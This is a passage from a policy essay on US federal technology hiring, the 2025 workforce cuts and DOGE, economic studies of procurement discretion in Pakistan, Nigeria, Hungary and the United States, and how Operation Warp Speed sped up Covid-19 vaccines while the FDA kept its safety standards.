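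The pilots support Pahlka's claim that much of the rigidity lay in practice rather than in the statute. They are weaker evidence that the new employees were better, since the Digital Service judged its own method and nobody can tell whether the old screening would have let the same 44 people through. The method also takes expert time. In the pooled round, each expert had to review about 42 applications on top of a normal job at an agency that was presumably already short of experts.

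Congress wrote the idea into law with the Chance to Compete Act, which President Biden signed on 23 December 2024, almost six years after the first pilots. Both chambers passed it without a roll-call vote, according to the Social Security Administration's *The President Signs S. 59, the “Chance to Compete Act of 2024”* (2025). Many agencies had been screening applicants with questionnaires that asked them to rate their own skills. The act directs agencies to move away from these, as Federal News Network's *More federal hiring reforms to come* explains, and to test applicants on the work the job involves. The bill Congress considered required agencies to prefer such tests for three years "to the maximum extent practicable", but let them use another kind of assessment if they gave their reasons.

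That wording could allow another cascade. Under *118th Congress Public Law 188*, the agency's own examining unit designates the experts who help with the tests, so a cautious unit can designate few people. OPM's *Chance to Compete Act of 2024 Consolidated Report to Congress* describes measurable progress at many agencies in dropping the questionnaires, but also a continuing need for money to develop and share good tests.

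When candidates are scarce or the need is critical, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) can grant direct hire authority, which lets an agency advertise a job and appoint a qualified applicant without ranking everyone who applied or giving preference to veterans. OPM did so for AI jobs after President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which also began an "AI talent surge". The surge hired around 250 people in its first year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. The US Digital Corps, a separate early-career scheme, had 70 fellows in its 2024 intake. Both numbers are small for a government with more than two million civilian employees.

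### What the 2025 cuts removed

A month before Donald Trump returned to office, Pahlka and Greenway (2024), in *The How We Need Now*, offered him and the new Congress an agenda for rebuilding state capacity. They describe a "bureaucratic anxiety cycle". Critics who doubt that an agency is legitimate demand more procedure, and officials hide behind it. The procedure leaves less time to deliver anything, and the poor results give the critics more to complain about. Emergencies sometimes break the cycle, but old habits return once the emergency passes. The agenda has four priorities:

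1. Hire the right people and fire the wrong ones.
2. Reduce procedural bloat.
3. Invest in digital systems and in the teams that build them.
4. Judge programmes by their outcomes and adjust them as results come in.

Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) analysed OPM data and found that 19,519 people in technology, data and telecommunications jobs left the government between 20 January 2025, when the new administration took office, and 31 December. Agencies hired few replacements, so the net loss was 17,228. Across all occupations, GAO reported that 22 major agencies had a net loss of nearly 256,000 employees, more than 11 per cent, between December 2024 and January 2026.

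Formal layoffs removed only about 450 of the technology staff. Most of the others who left retired, resigned or accepted the deferred resignation offer that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) and OPM first emailed to federal employees in January 2025, which warned that their jobs might be eliminated. Many of them dispute that they left voluntarily, saying that managers threatened them with layoffs or that the workplace had become toxic. Either way, the government did not choose most of the people it lost. Engineers with good offers elsewhere could leave most easily, so this was a poor way to remove the weakest staff.

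Recent hires had the least protection. A new federal employee normally spends at least a year on probation, when an agency can dismiss them with few formalities. Soon after the inauguration, agencies dismissed large numbers of these people. *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a court later found that OPM had wrongfully fired 25,000 of them, and that the government asked an appeals court in August 2026 to reverse that finding. Pew Research Center calculates that people with less than two years' service fell from 16.2 per cent of the workforce to 10.3 per cent during 2025. Part of that fall must come from hiring restrictions, because fewer new people joined as existing staff passed the two-year mark. Most people hired through the AI talent surge after February 2024 would still have been on probation when the dismissals began, though none of these counts shows how many of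 the 250 stayed.

The General Services Administration closed 18F, its in-house consultancy that helped other agencies with their technology, on 1 March 2025. Staff learned of it from an email sent at about 1 a.m. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Shutters Obama-Era Technology Office 18F* (2025) reported about 85 dismissal notices, while Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025) put the team at around 90. The email, which FedScoop quoted, called the office "non-critical" and cited guidance to cut non-essential consulting.

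The US Digital Service, which had developed the expert-assessment method with OPM, became the US DOGE Service on Trump's first day. In February 2025 it laid off about 40 people and kept about 65, according to an Associated Press report quoted by Common Dreams. Only one of the 40 was an engineer, Fortune (2025) reported. The others were mostly designers, product managers and staff who handled hiring and contracts. A team that wants to change how agencies recruit needs people who understand personnel rules, though DOGE may have seen these roles as overhead. Later that month 21 of the remaining staff resigned together, citing security risks and the compromise of core government systems in their letter, according to Nextgov/FCW's *21 legacy USDS staffers resign rather than work for DOGE* (2025). That left about 44 of the original 105 or so.

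Nextgov/FCW's analysis of the OPM data links the loss of technology staff to a stalled overhaul of a system for tracking diseases such as tuberculosis and to slower modernisation of the tax computers at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). One IRS research group lost 63 people who had worked on AI, according to a GAO report described in MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*. The IRS had 126 AI applications in use and planned more, but had not worked out what skills they required.

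OPM lost 1,052 people, or 35 per cent of its staff, between December 2024 and March 2026. According to GAO, the OPM office that provides personnel services to other agencies lost 36 per cent of its staff between the 2024 and 2026 budget years, and the office for workforce policy lost 45 per cent. Forty-one per cent of OPM's employees under 30 left. GAO asked for documents explaining the cuts and their effect on OPM's work. OPM commented on a draft of the report but provided no documents and declined to meet the auditors.

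### The US Tech Force

With this reduced staff, OPM took charge of replacing some of the lost technologists. In December 2025 the administration launched the US Tech Force, which aimed to hire 1,000 engineers and data specialists, most of them early in their careers, for two years each. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) explains that OPM assesses the applicants and gives agencies a shared list of those who pass, a kind of pooling the Digital Service had already tried. About 40 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, are to help with training and lend managers. Recruits earn between $150,000 and $200,000, compared with the $86,000 at which the Digital Corps started its Washington fellows.

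The programme had 6,000 applications by February 2026. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, had hoped to have all 1,000 people in place by the end of March. By May agencies had chosen between 180 and 200 people and only ten had started work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). Kupor blamed a "heavyweight process". Personnel officers in the agencies did not know whether laid-off federal staff had first claim on the jobs. Such staff usually do, but the programme's hiring authority exempts it from that rule. The officers were also not used to choosing from a list that another agency had drawn up. A technology chief at the housing department defended OPM and said that personnel offices were dealing with other priorities.

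Agencies had many candidates to choose from. On 2 June, Kupor told them in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (2026) that 1,829 qualified people were available for technology jobs through Tech Force and other schemes. An executive order on AI security issued the same day directed OPM to expand Tech Force's recruitment of cybersecurity specialists, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that the programme had about 500 engineers by mid-November, half its original goal, though Kupor said it was going really well.

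Five hundred people in eleven months is still about twice what the AI talent surge managed in a year. But the recruits enter at GS-14, one of the highest grades on the main federal pay scale, and a person familiar with the programme told Nextgov/FCW that applicants lacked the usual experience for it. The Interior Department's reform had shortened the selection stage, but Tech Force's delays came between selecting people and having them start work. Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, told a conference in November that hiring and security checks take so long that candidates accept other jobs. About eight months after the launch, according to CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say*, officials prepared to have software conduct the first interviews with Tech Force applicants. This may help less than it seems, because it would speed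 up a stage that was no longer the slowest.

### Weaker job protection for policy officials

To dismiss a tenured employee for poor work, an agency normally has to give notice, hear a reply and defend its decision on appeal. On 3 June 2026, President Trump's order *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* removed those steps for some senior officials by moving career posts that influence policy into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career. Agencies must still fill these posts on merit. To justify the change, the order cites surveys in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors thought they could remove somebody for serious misconduct, and only a quarter thought they could remove a seriously poor performer. Pahlka and Greenway also want agencies to be able to fire unsuitable staff.

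The law professor Nick Bednar counts more than 4,800 posts, held by about 8,000 people, in the order's 229-page appendix (Bednar 2026, *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*). OPM's director said that 97 per cent of them were at the top grade of the main pay scale or above. The administration had first estimated 50,000 people, and an official told reporters that it had no plans to add more, MeriTalk reported. Bednar suspects that the administration picked a small, senior group to improve its chances in court, and will extend the category if it wins. Unions and advocacy groups argue in their lawsuits that the change takes away tenure without notice or a hearing.

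Many of the listed posts deal with procurement, personnel and budgets, and some belong to epidemiologists and physicians at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Procurement and personnel officials are among those who say no in Pahlka's cascade. Their political superiors can now overrule them more easily, but the officials also have a new reason to fear any decision that goes wrong. Schedule Policy/Career reduces the independence of 8,000 people without giving them any new discretion. In Bersch and Fukuyama's Brazilian survey, greater independence from politicians went with better ratings of government.

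### Two readings of 2025

Defenders of the disruption can point out that the gentler methods had achieved little. The pooled pilot filled about 14 jobs, and the talent surge found 250 people in a year. In their view, offices where refusing is the safest choice for staff will not reform themselves, so someone from outside has to force the change and accept some damage. Greg Barbaccia, the government's chief information officer, told Nextgov/FCW early in 2026 that disruption was not bad in itself and that no major systems had failed across the board. Kupor said that the government's skills gaps existed long before the cuts.

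Critics reply that the administration cut staff but left the rules in place. Max Stier, who heads the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that promotes good government, said that some of the new recruitment programmes duplicate teams that the administration had closed. He also feared that the administration would fill the vacancies with loyalists. The share of federal workers under 30 fell from 8.9 to 7.9 per cent, although Kupor often complains that the government has too few young employees.

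The hiring figures mostly support the critics. Tech Force had recruited about one engineer for every 34 technology jobs lost, net, in 2025, and the recruits are mostly beginners. Other hiring in 2026 may have narrowed the gap. More important, the cuts did not simplify hiring. More than a year after they began, Kupor was still describing the process as heavyweight, and many of the people who knew how to run it had left. Tech Force avoided some of the rules by using a special hiring authority, as the talent surge had. Newhouse (2026), in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*, observes that the Biden administration had also used the methods Kupor recommended in June. The Trump administration did loosen some procedures by carrying out the Chance to Compete Act, which predates it, and introducing Schedule Policy/Career, but neither required the loss of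 17,000 technologists.

The rules DOGE ignored usually stayed in force for everyone else. Between January and March 2025 OPM gave 20 people connected with DOGE access to at least 14 of its computer systems, most of which held personal information. Some got full administrative rights before they had completed the mandatory security training. A federal court issued a preliminary injunction in June 2025, three months after OPM finished granting the access. In October 2026 the court ruled that OPM had broken the Privacy Act of 1974, according to MeriTalk's *Judge Rules OPM Violated Privacy Act*. By then OPM had found no evidence that anyone had copied the plaintiffs' data out of its systems.

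Barbaccia's point that few systems have failed deserves some weight, because staff numbers do not measure what an agency can still do. But old systems can run for years after the people who could build their replacements have left, so a first year without breakdowns is weak evidence that the government could build something new. Projects finishing sooner with fewer people would be better evidence in favour of the disruption, but its known effects on disease tracking and tax modernisation count against it.

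## Studies of what officials do with more discretion

The dismissals and hiring reforms in Washington changed too much at once to show what officials do when only the rules loosen. Purchasing and public works allow a cleaner test, because officials make thousands of similar decisions a year, governments record what each one cost, and they often loosen the rules for some officials or contracts but not others. Economists have studied such cases in Pakistan, Nigeria, Hungary and the United States. More freedom was associated with better results in every country except Hungary, where it raised prices and helped firms connected to the ruling party.

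### Punjab: buyers and their accountants

*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), by Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat, reports the only randomised experiment of the four studies. The researchers worked with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, and studied 600 officers in 26 districts who buy supplies for government offices. They gave some officers more autonomy, offered others bonuses for getting good value, did both for a third group, and changed nothing for the rest.

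Normally the government accountant's office must approve an officer's paperwork before a supplier gets paid, and it can delay the payment by asking for more documents. Officers with more autonomy could spend a cash balance without this approval, and the accountants could ask them only for documents on a fixed list. The study compared what officers paid for simple, standard goods, adjusting for the features of each item so that buying a lower-quality version did not count as a saving. Autonomy alone cut prices by 9 per cent with no loss of quality. Bonuses alone had little effect, and officers who got both did about as well as those who got only autonomy.

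The effects differed between districts. In some, approvals piled up until the end of the financial year, a sign that accountants were delaying them. Autonomy saved money in those districts because it let officers avoid delays that had been raising prices. Where accountants approved purchases promptly, autonomy did little, but bonuses worked because officers could get lower prices by trying harder. With a slow accountant, the extra effort was mostly wasted.

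Requiring approval for purchases moves power from the buyer to the approver, which reduces waste only if the approver serves the public better than the buyer does. Approvers in the slow districts of Punjab did not serve the public better than buyers did. The experiment has limits. The goods were simple enough for researchers to compare prices, and officers in every group had to report their purchases, so even those with the most freedom knew that the prices they paid were being recorded. Favouritism may also take longer to develop than the experiment lasted.

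### Nigeria and Ghana: monitoring and unfinished projects

Buying stationery is a small part of what governments do. In *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, Rasul and Rogger (2018) studied whether public bodies in Nigeria finished their projects. VoxEU's *Managing bureaucrats* describes these as mostly construction work by ministries and other federal agencies. Rasul and Rogger used independent engineers' assessments of how much of each of about 4,700 projects was complete. They matched these to a survey of how each organisation managed its staff, which scored officials' autonomy separately from the use of incentives and monitoring.

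In the 2013 version of *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, an increase of one standard deviation (a typical gap between organisations) in officials' autonomy was associated with project completion rates 18 per cent higher, while the same increase in incentives and monitoring was associated with rates 14 per cent lower. Thirty-eight per cent of the projects never started. Rasul and Rogger suggest that monitoring backfired because officials have many tasks and the incentives rewarded the wrong ones, and because managers judged performance subjectively, which gave staff reasons to please the manager instead of finishing the project.

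These management styles were not assigned at random. Managers may watch a failing team more closely and leave a reliable one alone, which would produce the same pattern even if monitoring did no harm. *Management and Bureaucratic Effectiveness*, by Rasul, Rogger and Williams, found associations in the same direction for autonomy and monitoring among 3,600 projects in Ghana. This makes a chance result unlikely, but management styles were not randomly assigned in that study either.

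### Hungary: choosing who may bid

Until 2011, Hungarian public bodies had to put most contracts out to open auction. The government then let them use an invitational procedure for contracts they expected to cost less than 25 million forints, about $90,000. They had to invite at least three firms but could exclude all others. In *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, Szucs (2017) examined about 51,000 contracts from 2009 to 2014, leaving out construction, to which this threshold did not apply. The share that used a high-discretion procedure rose from 3.5 per cent before the reform to more than half afterwards.

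Contracts soon clustered just below 25 million forints, and fewer than before fell just above it. Atlatszo, a Hungarian investigative news outlet, reported bids of 24.9 million and 24,999,999 forints. In one case, a security company in which the interior minister had an interest won a contract from the state development bank with a bid one forint under the limit.

Szucs measured the price of a contract as the winning bid relative to the buyer's advance estimate. At the threshold, contracts awarded by invitation cost about 9 per cent more than those awarded by auction, and the winners were about a third less productive. Some of that gap must come from the kind of buyer who prefers invitations, since a corrupt or incompetent agency would choose badly in an open auction too. Szucs used contract size to separate this from the effect of the invitations themselves. An agency with a budget of 27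 million forints can get under the limit by buying slightly less, but one with 60 million would have to cut its purchase by more than half, so buyers with large budgets mostly stayed with auctions. Szucs could therefore estimate how much of the gap came from differences between buyers by comparing how auction results changed at each contract size after 2011.

After this correction, discretion still raised prices by 6 to 8 per cent, depending on the method. The estimated loss of productivity fell to 10 to 12 per cent, and one of the two estimates is only weakly distinguishable from zero. The agencies that chose invitations tended to have winners who would have been less productive anyway, which is evidence against the view that the most competent buyers are the ones who seek flexibility.

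The evidence of favouritism is more direct. Szucs had researchers check whether the owners, managers or board members of the 500 largest winners of public contracts had ties to political parties. When a firm connected to the ruling party took part, its chance of winning was 28 percentage points higher under the invitational procedure, although that figure does not correct for sorting. Connected firms had no such advantage at the threshold before the reform. Agencies also gave up more contract value to stay under the limit when a connected firm was competing. Szucs estimates that the best threshold would have been between a quarter and a third of the one Hungary chose.

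The published version, Szucs (2024), *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, reaches the same conclusions. Neither version measures the quality of the goods, so part of the higher price could have bought better quality. Czech evidence makes that less likely. Baranek and Titl (2024), in *The Cost of Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found that favouring politically connected firms raised prices by 6 per cent of the estimated cost without improving quality. Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025) studied two changes to the Czech thresholds for construction contracts and found that narrowing officials' discretion lowered prices. In Italy, Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues, in *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement*, found that when a reform gave towns more discretion over public works, more contracts went to connected firms and fewer to productive ones.

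### The United States: where strict rules begin

American federal buyers face a similar line, called the simplified acquisition threshold. Below it, an officer can ask a few firms for informal quotations and choose one. Above it, the officer normally has to write a scoring plan, have a team score the bids, negotiate with the leading bidders and prepare for formal protests from the losers. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) studies what happened when the government raised this threshold from $100,000 to $150,000 at the start of the 2011 budget year, using data on federal contracts from 2006 to 2016, except those for research and development.

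Contracts bunched just under $100,000 before the change and just under $150,000 after it. Agencies did not seem to be splitting large purchases, because the same bunching appeared among offices that bought only once from a given firm in a year. Some contracts grew when the threshold rose, and agencies signed others that they otherwise would not have. Carril estimates that the higher threshold produced about 4,000 more contracts and over $500 million more spending a year.

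More spending is a benefit only if the contracts are worth having. Carril compared purchases of $100,000 to $150,000, which had moved from strict rules to simplified ones, with purchases of other sizes over the same years. Cost overruns fell by about $2,800 per contract, or 32 per cent, delays fell by nearly six days, or 7 per cent, and agencies terminated fewer contracts early. An index combining five such measures improved by about 0.03 standard deviations, which is small. Because a contract can run smoothly and still buy the wrong thing, Carril also checked the index against ratings of 390 federal computing projects by the agencies' own technology chiefs. Projects with better ratings also scored better on the index.

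He then built a model to find where the line should be. Let S be the gap between what a purchase is worth to the agency and what it costs the firm to supply. An "aligned" officer, who wants what the government wants, bargains and wins a share φ of S for the government. A misaligned officer, who may be corrupt or only lazy, pays the full value, so the government gains nothing. Strict rules force every officer to bargain but cost the two sides κ in paperwork, which leaves the government φ(S − κ). If a share λ of officers are aligned, and effects on the quality of the work are left aside, discretion is better on average when λS > S − κ, or

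λ > 1 − κ/S.

Suppose that equipment worth $140,000 to an agency costs the firm $100,000 to make, so S is $40,000. Carril's average κ is $12,800. Discretion is then better if more than 68 per cent of officers are aligned, and he estimates that 82 per cent are. For a purchase ten times as large with the same paperwork, the required share rises to 97 per cent, so strict rules are better. A threshold makes sense because the cost of paperwork stays roughly fixed while the possible waste grows with the contract. Carril puts the best threshold at $345,000 in 2019 dollars. The government has since raised the actual threshold to $250,000 and then, to adjust for inflation, to $350,000 (Department of Energy 2025). Because prices have risen since 2019, the new threshold is still somewhat below his estimate.

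The 82 per cent is the least secure number in the study. The model assumes that discretion improves the work under an aligned officer and worsens it under a misaligned one, so any drop in performance above the line counts as evidence that officers are aligned. Performance could also fall there because strict procedures favour firms that are good at paperwork, whether or not the officers are aligned. Carril acknowledges that more freedom might tempt some officers or attract a different kind of recruit, but the model treats λ as fixed. His best threshold also lies beyond the range of contracts, $50,000 to $200,000, on which he estimated the model.

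### Why the results differ

Carril's explanation is that officials in some places share their government's aims more than in others, so the same freedom helps in one country and hurts in another. The Hungarian findings fit this. But Szucs measured prices and who won contracts, while Carril measured overruns and delays. An American officer who favoured a friend's firm could overpay for work that arrived on time, and Carril's measures would not detect it. His study assumes that officers who do not share the government's aims overpay, but does not measure whether they do. Discretion may therefore have raised some American prices too.

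The kind of discretion also differed. Hungarian buyers could now decide which firms competed, while Punjab's officers could pay without waiting for an accountant. *Rules, discretion, and corruption in procurement* (Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, 2025) uses a confidential Italian database of firms and officials whom the authorities had investigated for corruption. Negotiated contracts were associated with corruption only when officials had also limited competition. On this evidence, a government that wants faster purchasing could cut the paperwork and still let any firm make an offer.

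Fukuyama's model, in which more capable officials do best with more freedom, does poorly when applied country by country. In 2013 he thought that Nigeria needed more rules, yet the Nigerian organisations that gave officials more autonomy finished more projects. More freedom also worked in Pakistan but failed in Hungary, which is much richer. Other evidence supports him. Bosio, Djankov, Glaeser and Shleifer (2022) compared purchasing laws in 187 countries and found that stricter laws went with better results only where the public sector had little capacity. However, officials' practice can differ from the law. Hoekman and Tas (2022), in *Discretion and Public Procurement Outcomes*, studied contracts in 33 countries and found no link between the discretion allowed by law and average costs, but higher prices where officials were more restrictive in practice. Pahlka's cascade of rigidity would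 produce that result.

Part of the conflict disappears once we also consider the supervisor. Fukuyama's diagram rates only the agency that does the work. But when a government takes a decision away from a purchasing officer, somebody else makes it, and the officer should have more freedom if that person is slower or less honest. Punjab's officers may have been ordinary by international standards and still better placed to decide than accountants who left approvals until June. Rasul and Rogger similarly attribute their result to badly designed supervision, and do not claim that Nigerian officials were especially able.

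Capacity also has to include officials' aims, because officials who want to please the ruling party will use their skill and freedom to do so. Carril's λ captures this better than a measure of training or pay would. Even with these changes, the four studies test the model only loosely, because none measured staff ability and then compared how more and less able staff used the same freedom. The model allows for both too little and too much autonomy, so anyone can fit it to Nigeria by assuming that its agencies had too little and to Hungary by assuming that its buyers had too much.

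### Rare decisions with high stakes

An order to withdraw an AI model or an emergency contract for a new technology differs from a purchase of office supplies mainly in that people can learn much less from it. Researchers in Punjab could tell good buying from bad because hundreds of officers bought the same goods. A decision that a government makes once in ten years allows no similar comparison. Officials also get no practice at it, and a supervisor who reviews it afterwards cannot easily tell bad judgment from bad luck.

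Average results also matter less when one very bad decision may not be recoverable. A government can accept that some procurement officers will waste money if the rest save more, because the small losses and gains add up over thousands of contracts. Carril notes that a risk-averse government would want stricter rules than his model recommends, and the model already favours stricter rules as the stakes grow, because κ/S shrinks towards zero.

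But the model has no term for delay. In a routine purchase a delay of a few weeks does little harm, so the paperwork is the main burden. In an emergency the value of acting may disappear while officials complete the steps. If delay destroys a fraction d of the value, discretion is better when λ > 1 − d − κ/S. For a very large decision the last term is negligible, so discretion is better if delay would destroy a larger share of the value than the share of officials who would misuse their freedom. With Carril's 82 per cent for λ, delay would have to destroy more than 18 per cent of the value. Vaccine buying in 2020 probably met that condition, since more people died with each month of waiting, but many decisions that officials describe as urgent would not. The formula also favours discretion too much, because it assumes that a misaligned official at worst achieves nothing, when a bad order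 can do harm.

Favouritism could be worse in large decisions than in small ones, or less of a problem. More money and influence are at stake in a large decision, and Hungarian agencies went to greater lengths when connected firms were involved. But journalists and rival firms watch large decisions closely, while almost nobody watches a contract for 24.9 million forints. Some democracies prefer checking decisions afterwards to checking them in advance, but a study by Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, cited by Szucs, found that rigorous audits made buyers more eager to use less formal procedures.

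Regulatory inspections are closer to overseeing AI companies than purchasing is. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with an environmental regulator in India that doubled its inspections of some factories, assigning the extra visits at random. Pollution barely fell, because the inspectors had already found most of the worst offenders through visits they chose themselves. The researchers estimate that inspections the regulator chose cut pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones would. Those inspectors knew the factories well, whereas a body that tests new AI models has less experience to draw on, because each model may fail in ways that the last one did not.

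The finding about thresholds is the most likely to carry over to AI. In Hungary and the United States, buyers changed the size of their purchases to stay on whichever side of a threshold suited them. A rule that applies to training runs above 10^26 operations would give AI developers the same reason to keep their runs just below that number.

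## Operation Warp Speed and what it kept of the normal process

Operation Warp Speed was the US government's programme to develop, make and buy Covid-19 vaccines. Studies of routine purchasing are of little help with rare, very high-stakes decisions like this one. The health and defence departments announced the programme on 15 May 2020. The FDA authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 11 December, 210 days after the announcement, and Moderna's a week later. New vaccines can take 10 to 20 years, according to Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, which introduces the findings of Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic.

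The 210 days do not include earlier work. The health department had funded three companies in March and April, and the first trials in people began in March. Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines use mRNA, genetic instructions that make the body's cells produce a piece of the virus for the immune system to recognise. In 2013, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had granted Moderna up to $24.6 million to work on this method.

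The programme aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Americans received their first injections on 14 December 2020, but production lagged. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) found that companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January. By late March the total was 226 million, and people had received about 148 million of them.

### Who carried the financial risk

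A company normally tests a vaccine on a few dozen people, then on hundreds, then on thousands, and pauses between phases to study the results. The pauses help it choose the next step and limit its losses, because the last phase costs the most and many vaccines fail. Under Warp Speed, the government took on much of that financial risk, so companies could overlap the phases. One company told GAO that it reviewed its middle-phase data in three weeks instead of the usual six months or so. Companies also started large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. They risked making worthless doses so that people would not have to wait for a factory to start up if a vaccine succeeded.

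Officials also backed six vaccines at once. If each had a 30 per cent chance of working and they failed independently, backing six instead of one would raise the chance of getting a vaccine from 30 per cent to 1 − 0.7^6, or 88 per cent. Vaccines made by the same method may fail for the same reason, so officials chose two from each of three methods, including two methods that no licensed vaccine had used. All six still targeted the virus's spike protein, and would probably have failed together if that had been the wrong target.

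The government then promised to buy the product. GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021) sets out the first production deals, each for 100 million doses.

| Company | Award | Value | Government pays | US authorisation by 27 March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | July 2020 | $1.95bn | On delivery, after authorisation | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | August 2020 | $1.2bn | At milestones | 18 December 2020 |
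| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | August 2020 | $1bn | At milestones | 27 February 2021 |
| Novavax | July 2020 | $1.6bn | At milestones | None |
| Sanofi, with GSK | July 2020 | $1.8bn | At milestones | None |
| AstraZeneca | October 2020 | $1.2bn | At milestones | None |

More than half of this money was for vaccines that the FDA had not authorised by late March. The spending was a form of insurance, and although some of it turned out to be unnecessary, the sums were small beside the harm from the pandemic. By the end of 2020 the two departments had committed about $13 billion to vaccines, while Congress's first big relief law that year provided more than $2 trillion.

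Pfizer took no federal money for development, but it had a guaranteed buyer for 100 million doses at $19.50 each. Because it was the first company to succeed, its contract is sometimes used to argue that the programme mattered less than is generally thought. Moderna relied on the government much more. It received $430 million for trials and other development work, regular payments while it built up production, and a bonus of $3 a dose for winning authorisation by the end of January. The other five companies let officials into their factories to watch for problems, and agreed that another manufacturer could make the vaccine for the government if they abandoned it. Pfizer accepted neither condition, so the government risked less money on it but also had less control.

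The Defense Production Act, the Cold War law that BIS later cited for its AI reporting proposal, let officials move vaccine orders to the front of a supplier's queue. By December 2020 they had done this for 18 supply contracts. These priority ratings did not increase supply, so other customers had to wait longer. One factory was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for materials that had taken a week before the pandemic.

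The health department also borrowed much of its capacity from the military. Moncef Slaoui, a former GSK vaccines executive, advised on the science, and Gustave Perna, an army general, ran operations. Army engineers oversaw factory expansions, and the programme asked for 16 military staff to do quality control at two plants until the owners could hire their own.

### Contracts outside the normal rules

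The government awarded part of the money through other transaction agreements, contracts to which the Federal Acquisition Regulation does not apply. The two sides can negotiate their own terms on payment, patents and termination, starting from what GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) calls a "blank sheet of paper". An agency needs specific permission from Congress to use these agreements. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2021) traces them to the 1958 law that created NASA, and reports that DARPA began using them for advanced research in 1989. Small technology firms often prefer them because ordinary federal contracts can require special accounting systems and put the firms' intellectual property at risk.

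Three departments committed at least $12.5 billion through such agreements in the first year of the pandemic, including $8.9 billion for vaccines. For the six vaccine agreements that GAO timed, the median time from asking for offers to making an award was 54 days, compared with about nine months for a sample of 129 weapons contracts before the pandemic.

The comparison does not show that the agreements were the reason for the speed. GAO had also timed 11 of the Pentagon's other transaction agreements from before the pandemic, and their median was nearly ten months. Neither sample was representative, but the type of contract alone had not made the Pentagon fast. The government also used ordinary procurement contracts for Moderna's production deal and its later purchases from Pfizer.

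Other causes fit the evidence better. Four of the vaccine agreements were additions to a deal that the Army had signed in 2016 with a consortium, a standing group of companies interested in medical defence. The general terms already existed, so officials negotiated only the details. Sanofi, Novavax and AstraZeneca began work two to five months before they settled the details of their agreements. Congress had also relaxed the checks. A senior Army official could approve deals of more than $500 million, which would normally have gone to an under secretary of defence, and the Pentagon could notify Congress after signing instead of 30 days before. It notified Congress within a week each time.

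The health department could not have done this alone. Its own authority for such agreements covered advanced research but not production, and an outside review in March 2021 found that its contracting policies were out of date. Its senior contracting officials told GAO that they had too few staff, with too little expertise, to handle the demands of the pandemic. The Army's contracting staff filled that gap, which a waiver of the rules would not have done.

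### What the FDA did not relax

The FDA can issue an emergency use authorisation, which temporarily allows a product that it has not licensed. It need only reasonably believe that the product may work and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. Earlier in 2020 the agency had authorised hydroxychloroquine this way, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted as a treatment for Covid-19, and then withdrawn the authorisation within three months.

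For Covid-19 vaccines, the FDA went well beyond the legal minimum by requiring clear and compelling evidence from at least one large, well-designed trial. Moderna enrolled about 30,000 volunteers and Pfizer more than 43,000, and each company randomly assigned them to receive the vaccine or a placebo. In Pfizer's main analysis, 162 people who received the placebo fell ill with Covid-19, compared with 8 who received the vaccine. The groups were almost the same size, so the vaccine prevented about 95 per cent of cases (1 − 8/162).

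Boards of outside experts monitored the trials. Unlike the companies, they could see the results for each group while a trial was running, and they could recommend stopping it. AstraZeneca halted its American trial in early September after a volunteer in Britain fell ill, and restarted it only in late October. Johnson & Johnson paused its trial for part of October.

The FDA also wanted a median of two months' safety follow-up after the last dose, meaning that at least half of the volunteers had to reach that point. The White House blocked the guidance, saying there was "no clinical or medical reason" for the wait, according to WHYY's *FDA publishes vaccine guidelines opposed by White House* (2020). The presidential election was on 3 November, and Trump had repeatedly said that a vaccine could be ready by then. Moderna's volunteers started receiving injections on 27 July and needed a second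 dose 28 days later. The first of them could reach two months of follow-up on 24 October at the earliest, and the trial could not meet the FDA's median before the election.

On 6 October the FDA put the standard online in the briefing papers for a public meeting of its vaccine advisers. The White House approved the guidance shortly afterwards, according to The Washington Post's *White House clears Food and Drug Administration coronavirus vaccine standards it tried to derail*. Trump called the new rules "just another political hit job" in a tweet quoted by AFP's *US agency wants 2 months safety data before approving COVID-19 vaccine* (2020). Seven former heads of the FDA had publicly demanded the guidance the week before. The standard would also have been hard to stop by then, because the FDA had already given it to every company and could refuse any application that fell short.

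Some of the health workers and high-risk people who were due the first doses must have caught the virus in the extra weeks it took to collect two months of safety data. The case for waiting was that the government meant to give the vaccine to hundreds of millions of healthy people. Most side effects appear within about six weeks of vaccination, so two months of follow-up would reveal most of them. A full licence normally needs at least six months, and Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine division, described two months as "reasonably aggressive, but not too conservative". Former FDA officials also feared that people would refuse a vaccine that looked rushed for political reasons.

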